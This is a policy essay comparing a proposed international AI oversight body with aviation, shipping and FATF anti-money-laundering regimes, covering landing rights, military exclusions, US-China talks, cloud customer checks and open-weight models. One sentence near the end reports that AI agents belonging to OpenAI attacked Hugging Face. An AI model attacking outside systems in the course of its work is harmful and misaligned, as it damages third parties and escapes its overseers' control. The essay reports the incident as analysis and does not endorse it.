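The shrimp case suggests that certifying states can be lawful if the certifier is even-handed. A club of rich countries that wrote its own AI standards and then banned everyone else's goods would be in a weaker legal position than an IAIO that had invited all states to take part. WTO law may also matter less than it did in 2001, because the Appellate Body has lacked enough members to hear appeals since December 2019. A government that loses a case can therefore block the result by appealing.

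### Why states obey aviation and shipping rules

A government that wants its airlines to fly abroad needs other governments' consent. The Chicago Convention recognises each state's complete sovereignty over the airspace above its territory, and Article 6 forbids scheduled international flights without that state's permission. Even a small country can be useful to a large one if it lies under a busy route. Shipping nations similarly depend on each other's ports.

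The 52 governments at the 1944 conference agreed on technical safety in little more than a month, partly because they left routes and fares to bilateral deals. Trager and colleagues cite this speed as a reason to think governments could agree on the structure of an AI regime within six months of a summit.

But aviation soon linked safety to commerce. The bilateral deals that grant landing rights now usually contain a safety clause, which lets either government suspend the other's airlines if they fall below ICAO's minimum standards. Governments negotiate the two separately, then use landing rights to enforce safety. An AI agreement that left all commercial matters to other forums would need a similar link between safety and commerce.

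The Soviet Union stayed away from the 1944 Chicago conference and joined ICAO only in 1970. The safety regime worked for those 26 years without one of the two superpowers because Soviet aircraft couldn't land in Paris or London without permission. This precedent offers only limited reassurance to anyone who doubts that the United States and China will both join an AI regime, because someone in Paris can download a Chinese open-weight model without government permission.

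### What AI leaders need from other states

The United States depends on other countries for AI. In November 2026, it and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.) The partners include Japan, South Korea, India, Britain and the United Arab Emirates. The ten countries promised to work together against theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology and to protect ports, power supplies and networks. The declaration doesn't commit them to testing models, but it shows that the United States will sign agreements on AI when it needs something that other states have.

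The United States also needs metals from China. Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?* describes American efforts to rely less on Chinese rare earths, which manufacturers use in magnets and electronics. China had suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. China, in turn, wants fewer restrictions on chips.

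The two leading AI states can hurt each other, as two countries with busy airlines can, but they use that power to bargain over trade. Neither has offered to sell minerals or chips in return for safety tests, and each is trying to depend less on the other. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was placing few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip it is allowed to buy, while it tried to build its own supply, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A Chinese airline, by contrast, can't build a substitute for landing in Los Angeles.

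Access to customers is the closest thing AI has to landing rights. French President Emmanuel Macron argued in November that countries should make market access conditional on accepting the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call. Such a condition could work for the EU, whose customers American companies would not want to lose. Barbados could not impose it alone, because most countries need the leading AI companies more than those companies need them.

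Rivals may also have a reason to cooperate besides trade. Trager and colleagues say the permanent members of the UN Security Council all want to prevent global catastrophes and to stop small groups from using AI to threaten them. They compare this with the nuclear powers' shared wish to keep other states from getting nuclear weapons. But they think the great powers' interests diverge more in AI than in aviation or atomic energy, partly because they might use inspections to learn about each other's best companies. They are therefore unsure whether the IAIO should be a UN agency.

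### Military aircraft and military AI

Article 3 of the Chicago Convention limits the agreement to civil aircraft and excludes "state aircraft", which include any used by military, customs or police services. State aircraft may not fly over another country without special authorisation, and governments must have due regard for the safety of civil aircraft when they write rules for their state aircraft. SOLAS, the shipping safety treaty, also exempts warships. Few governments would have signed either treaty if it had let foreign officials inspect their bombers or destroyers.

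The exclusion works fairly well because a particular aircraft does one job at a time. The US Air Force's KC-46 tanker is based on the Boeing 767 airliner, but an inspector who finds a KC-46 at an airport can see that it belongs to the Air Force, which can't be using it to carry airline passengers at the same time.

A company can serve the same model weights to a hospital and an army at the same time. In July 2025, the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, all of which also sell AI to the public. An army could also download an open-weight model without telling the developer.

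Trager and colleagues exclude military and intelligence AI from the IAIO, but they define the exclusion in two ways. In one place, they say the distinction depends on how people use the technology. Elsewhere, they define civilian AI as everything except systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes. A commercial model that an army buys is military by the first definition and civilian by the second. Under the first definition, a company might escape some oversight by selling to a defence ministry. Under the second, auditors would examine how states regulate models that soldiers rely on, and governments might refuse to cooperate.

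The builder's identity is probably the better test, because it would leave far fewer models outside the regime. The paper gives several reasons for starting with civilian AI. Companies do most of the leading work. In 2022, American firms invested about $47 billion in AI and the US government about $3 billion. Arms control is slow, and safety rules for civilian models could also improve the military systems built on them. The case for starting with civilian AI would weaken if governments began to train their most capable models themselves, and strict civilian rules might give them a reason to do so.

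### Where governments stood in December 2026

Almost two-thirds of the leaders who spoke at the UN General Assembly in September 2026 mentioned AI, but they wanted different things. Türkiye proposed a UN convention, Singapore a framework convention, and Britain a set of global principles. Germany and Singapore called for mandatory tests and incident reports. More than 30 countries, led by Finland and Norway, urged governments to build on existing UN bodies while considering whether AI needs a new one.

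On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that he wanted it by 2027, with credible independent oversight. He was due to leave office at the end of December, so his successor would have to pursue it.

Two days later, a General Assembly committee voted on a modest draft resolution that would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 79 votes in favour, 57 against and 47 abstentions, after objections from the United States and the EU. Fewer than half of the countries that took part supported it. The General Assembly planned an informal meeting on AI for 15 December, ahead of a global dialogue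 in May 2027, but none of this amounts to a plan for auditing states.

#### The US-China dialogue

In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Bessent said the talks were meant to help the two countries prevent misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models, and set up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). VOA reported that week that the channel was not yet working and that communication still depended largely on senior officials contacting each other directly.

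According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. The agreement covers military AI, which Trager and colleagues would leave until later, but the published accounts mention no way to check compliance. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries' data centres. When asked about the American supply-chain declaration, China's foreign ministry said that China opposes "closed, exclusive groupings" on AI. It would presumably object in the same way to an IAIO that began as a group of American allies.

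#### The White House accord

The main American safety agreement is between the government and companies. On 29 September, Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page accord. It calls for each company to have internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee to follow up problems, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. The accord is voluntary, but lawyers at Arnold & Porter think it could shape what people expect of a reasonable company, even one that didn't sign (*What's In A Name?*, 2026).

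On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on some dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies are to form a safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have the board committee meet by the end of January. The companies will hire their own auditors, as shipowners hire private surveyors. But a flag state has a legal duty to oversee its ships, and the accord creates no such duty.

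The United States would therefore probably fail an IAIO audit today. The government can act forcefully, as its order to Anthropic in June showed, but it has no federal licensing law for frontier models and no regulator to apply one. The EU, with its AI Act and AI Office, would come closer to passing. American companies make many of the world's most capable models, so if the IAIO's first members banned goods made with AI from uncertified states, they would have to turn away a large share of their own imports. But if they exempted the United States, other countries would have little reason to accept the audits.

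## Financial rules as a test: control without physical assets

In aviation and shipping, inspectors have a machine to register, examine or turn away. Money in a bank account is only a computer entry with no serial number, and its owner can send it abroad in seconds. Nearly every country has still agreed to follow international rules against laundering it. If those rules work, an AI regime may not need physical objects to inspect either.

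### How the Financial Action Task Force puts pressure on states

The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989. It has about 40 members, including most large economies. Most other countries belong to regional bodies that have promised to follow its standards, which brings its wider network to more than 200 jurisdictions (FATF, 2026).

FATF issues recommendations, which have no treaty force. It recommends that governments require banks to verify who their customers are, understand what they use their accounts for, and examine high-risk customers more closely, which bankers call "know your customer". Governments write the recommendations into national law, and national regulators fine banks that fail to comply. Standard Chartered, a British bank, paid $1.1 billion for money-laundering and sanctions failures.

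Next, officials from other countries evaluate each state. They rate its laws on a four-step scale from compliant to non-compliant and judge whether the laws work in practice. The current round of evaluations began in late 2025 and will take nearly six years, according to *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), an Inter-American Development Bank working paper.

FATF gives a country with too many failing ratings time to improve, then names it publicly if it makes too little progress. Countries on the grey list have agreed to a plan for fixing their problems. The black list contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, and FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against the first two. FATF normally revises both lists three times a year, so it can respond to changes much faster than its evaluations suggest. On 30 October 2026 it took Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic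 Republic of Congo and Monaco off the grey list and told Vietnam to show real improvement by February 2027, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026).

Banks then apply the pressure, although grey-listing doesn't formally restrict any payment. National Law Review notes that FATF doesn't ask banks to run extra checks on every customer connected to a grey-listed country. But banks have to judge risk, and a public list is easy to feed into a scoring system. A bank may respond by charging customers in the listed country more, delaying their payments or closing their accounts.

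Closing an account does the most harm when the customer is another bank. A Manila bank with no American branch needs an account at a bank that can handle dollars, known as a correspondent bank. If the correspondent closes that account, all of the Manila bank's customers have trouble sending or receiving dollars.

### Do the lists change what governments do?

Julia Morse, the political scientist who described ICAO as a body that leaves enforcement to others, wrote *The Bankers' Blacklist*, a book about FATF. In a talk published by the UCLA Burkle Center, she said that fewer than ten countries had made terrorist financing a crime in 2001. About 20 had strong laws against it in 2009, and more than 100 did about six years later. FATF issued the first of its current lists in February 2010. The September 2001 attacks alone can't explain the timing, because many of the laws that governments passed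 soon afterwards had large gaps.

Morse (2019) argues in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* that international banks moved resources away from listed states, which made it more expensive for those states to keep ignoring the standards. In her account of the Philippines, foreign banks' lending to Philippine banks changed little when FATF first listed the country, but fell sharply once FATF threatened a more serious listing. The companies that transfer migrant workers' wages home then pushed the government for reform. In many listed countries, bankers have lobbied for regulation, which they usually lobby against.

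Other political scientists reran Morse's statistical test and reached a different conclusion. In her data, listing was associated with a fall of about 14% in lending by foreign banks, but missing figures had reduced the sample to ten countries. When they used 47 listed countries and 88 that FATF had never listed, the fall was less than 3% and could have been due to chance. These researchers think governments reform because they expect financial harm, whether or not it comes. Banks can consult many other lists and buy detailed information about individual customers.

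The most recent evidence is closer to Morse's view. Lagarda and Verastegui looked for a sudden change in the money flowing into a country when FATF published a listing, and also compared longer periods while controlling for many other economic influences. They found that inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, or about $325 million to $650 million a quarter for a country with an annual GDP of $100 billion. The effect was concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital.

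Under both accounts, governments changed their laws. The dispute matters for AI because FATF's list has built up a frightening reputation since 2010. A new AI list would have no such reputation, so it would have to do real financial damage to a few countries before others took it seriously.

### Does money laundering fall?

The evidence on crime is much weaker than the evidence on laws. Lagarda and Verastegui say that their results don't show whether laundering declines. In 2011, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized probably about 0.2% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. That estimate is old and rough, and it leaves out deterrence, since it doesn't count criminals who keep their money out of banks because of the checks. Still, it is hard to call the system successful if authorities seize so little.

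FATF's own evaluations are also discouraging. Its president, Giles Thomson, said in October 2026 that evaluators had rated 84% of the outcomes they assessed in the world's least developed countries as having low effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. He also said that in Thailand stolen money can leave the financial system within three to five minutes, while victims take an average of 20 hours to notice the fraud.

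Rich countries with good laws have had enormous failures too. Between 2007 and 2015, the small Estonian branch of Denmark's Danske Bank handled about €200 billion for foreign customers, much of it suspicious. Neither Estonia nor Denmark was on the grey list. Researchers posing as customers with obvious warning signs have also found low compliance among banks, including in the leading financial centres.

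### The cost to listed countries

Listing also hurts people who haven't laundered money. International donors and commercial banks often treat a whole grey-listed country as high-risk and slow or stop payments to it, according to a Just Security article on African civic groups. A family waiting for wages from abroad may pay more or wait longer because its government hasn't passed a law.

Lagarda and Verastegui find that only 40% to 70% of the lost inflow returns after FATF removes a country from its list, probably because banks that have ended a relationship are slow to rebuild it. A country that lost $500 million a quarter would still be missing $150 million to $300 million a quarter. FATF has recognised part of the problem, and in October it agreed on tailored assessments for countries with little administrative capacity, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action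 against evolving financial crime threats* (2026).

A list of countries for AI could do similar harm. A cloud company that earned little in a listed country might stop serving a university there rather than pay staff to check what the university's researchers were doing.

### Why governments can use banks this way

It is hard to spend a large sum of money without a bank. A drug dealer can buy dinner with cash, but to buy an office building he generally has to get the money into an account. Governments therefore only have to license and supervise the banks, which are far fewer than their customers. Each bank has a name for every account, keeps a record of every transfer and can refuse to make one.

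Banks also watch each other. The correspondent bank in New York can lose its licence or pay a large fine if it handles dirty money for the bank in Manila, so it asks that bank what checks it runs. The Manila bank has to answer because it needs the dollars. American regulators therefore influence a bank they have never visited.

### Could cloud companies do the same for AI?

Heim and colleagues, cited by Ansari, compare cloud companies to banks because many AI developers rent computing power from them. They suggest the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) as a model for coordinating national rules on computing without a formal treaty. A cloud company would have to find out who really owns a customer, who runs it and why it wants thousands of chips. It could refuse or suspend a customer whose answers were unsatisfactory, as cloud companies already suspend accounts for other reasons.

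The checks need not be very intrusive. Egan and Heim, also cited by Ansari, propose that cloud companies add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of a legal threshold. The companies would not need to read customers' data or code, and a student who rents one chip for an afternoon would not come near the threshold.

A large customer could try to stay below the threshold by using several providers. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some criminals split their cash into deposits of $9,000. Ansari describes an equivalent for computing. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, took about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which its developers could in theory have split among cloud companies as 58 jobs of 10^22 FLOP. The jobs would have to exchange results to produce one model, which might reveal that they were connected. But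 the developers of INTELLECT-1, a later model, trained it on scattered computers that synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Cloud companies, which compete with each other, would probably have to share customer information to notice such a pattern.

Cloud companies also have less reason than banks to enforce each other's standards. A bank in Manila needs a bank in New York to complete a dollar payment, but a cloud company can train a model without help from one in another country. If American providers refused to deal with a careless foreign provider, that provider would lose little unless governments also cut off its supply of new chips.

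Even a perfect identity check shows only who the customer is. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, and an identity check would not have led any cloud company to refuse OpenAI's business. Such checks are more useful for stopping sanctioned companies and anonymous criminals than for preventing accidents at respectable laboratories.

#### The American proposal for identity checks

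The United States has begun work on such checks but has not completed them. In January 2021, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities, mainly to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers anonymously. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for another rule requiring these companies to report foreign customers who used their services to train large models.

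The department published a draft rule covering both in January 2024. It would have required cloud companies to collect details such as a customer's name, address, means of payment and internet addresses, and to certify their checks to the department every year. But Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the department issued a final rule. His own 2021 order remained in force, so identity checks still had a legal basis, but no binding rule required companies to carry them out.

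The 2023 order directed the department to propose customer checks in computing but did not itself impose them, so Ansari is too generous in treating it as a working precedent. The draft rule shows that officials could write such a rule, but not how many false identities cloud companies would have caught or how many customers would have moved to providers abroad.

### Model companies, model hosts and payment firms

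A company that sells access to its own model is better placed than a cloud company to know its customers, because it can see their requests as well as their names. In 2025, OpenAI began asking organisations for government-issued ID before they could use some of its advanced models in their own software. But Anthropic reported fraudulent accounts and could not tell which users were foreign, which suggests that AI companies know their customers less well than banks do.

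Sites that host open-weight models are weaker intermediaries because they cannot control copies that people have already downloaded. They could ask for a name before each download, but a developer can release a model without them, as Mistral did in 2023 by posting a link to a file-sharing network.

Payment firms can force a site that needs revenue to change its rules within weeks, but they cannot stop people from sharing free files with each other, because there are no payments to block. In May 2025, Civitai, a site that hosts image-generating models, banned models made to depict real people after pressure from payment companies. Its card processor stopped serving it anyway. In July, the news site 404 Media reported that users had uploaded copies of more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

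### Computers that pass through no intermediary

Ansari points out that the comparison with banks is limited, because an organisation that runs AI on its own computers doesn't go through a cloud company. This objection is weaker for training frontier models, because few organisations own enough chips to do it, and a government could license them directly, much as it licenses banks. The government would then rely on these organisations to report on themselves, instead of on a supplier with a separate interest in obeying the law.

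The objection is very strong for running a finished model, which takes only a few chips, or an ordinary laptop if the model is small. People who run a model this way don't need an account, and nobody else has to approve their requests or even know about them.

Financial regulators face a similar problem with cash, which people can hand over without a bank. FATF asks governments to make travellers declare large amounts at the border. Cash is also awkward to move, since a million dollars in $100 notes weighs about 10 kilograms. Most importantly, money is useful only if someone else accepts it, so a criminal with a lot of cash eventually has to deal with a bank, a car dealer or an estate agent. By contrast, a downloaded model is useful to its owner even if nobody else knows they have it.

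Cryptocurrency is a closer comparison because people can hold it on their own devices and send it to each other directly. In 2019, FATF extended its detailed standards to the exchanges where people trade cryptocurrency for ordinary money. Exchanges are a reasonable target because most criminals eventually want to pay for things in dollars or euros. But large gaps remained seven years later, and in October 2026 FATF's members agreed to "significantly accelerate" the use of those standards in countries with large cryptocurrency markets, according to The Tribune. AI regulators should expect to do worse, because people usually want to bring cryptocurrency back to a regulated business, and the owner of a model file never has to.

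### What finance does without, and what it replaces

Finance shows that an international regime can do without registered physical objects. Banks identify the customer and the account and don't need to number each dollar. An AI regulator could likewise keep a register of companies and large customers even if it never found a good way to number models.

Money also resembles general-purpose AI because it has no narrow use that regulators could test. Governments don't certify money as safe before people spend it. Instead, banks monitor customers and payments for suspicious activity, and AI companies can do the same for activity on their own servers. Monitoring works better against fraud than against help with a biological weapon, because a bank can sometimes freeze stolen money after a suspicious transfer, while an AI company can't take back an answer that a user has already read.

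Governments still need a point of control and a responsible state. In finance, the licensed bank takes the place of the port, and the state that supervises it takes the place of the flag state. FATF grades those states, much as Trager and colleagues' proposed AI organisation would. If no intermediary stands between a user and a downloaded model, a government has nobody to license, and other governments have no equivalent of a correspondent account to close if they want to punish it for lax supervision.

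FATF has also lasted for more than 35 years without a reliable measure of how much money laundering it prevents. An AI regime could survive in the same way, with governments passing laws and companies checking identity documents, while nobody knew whether a catastrophe had become less likely.
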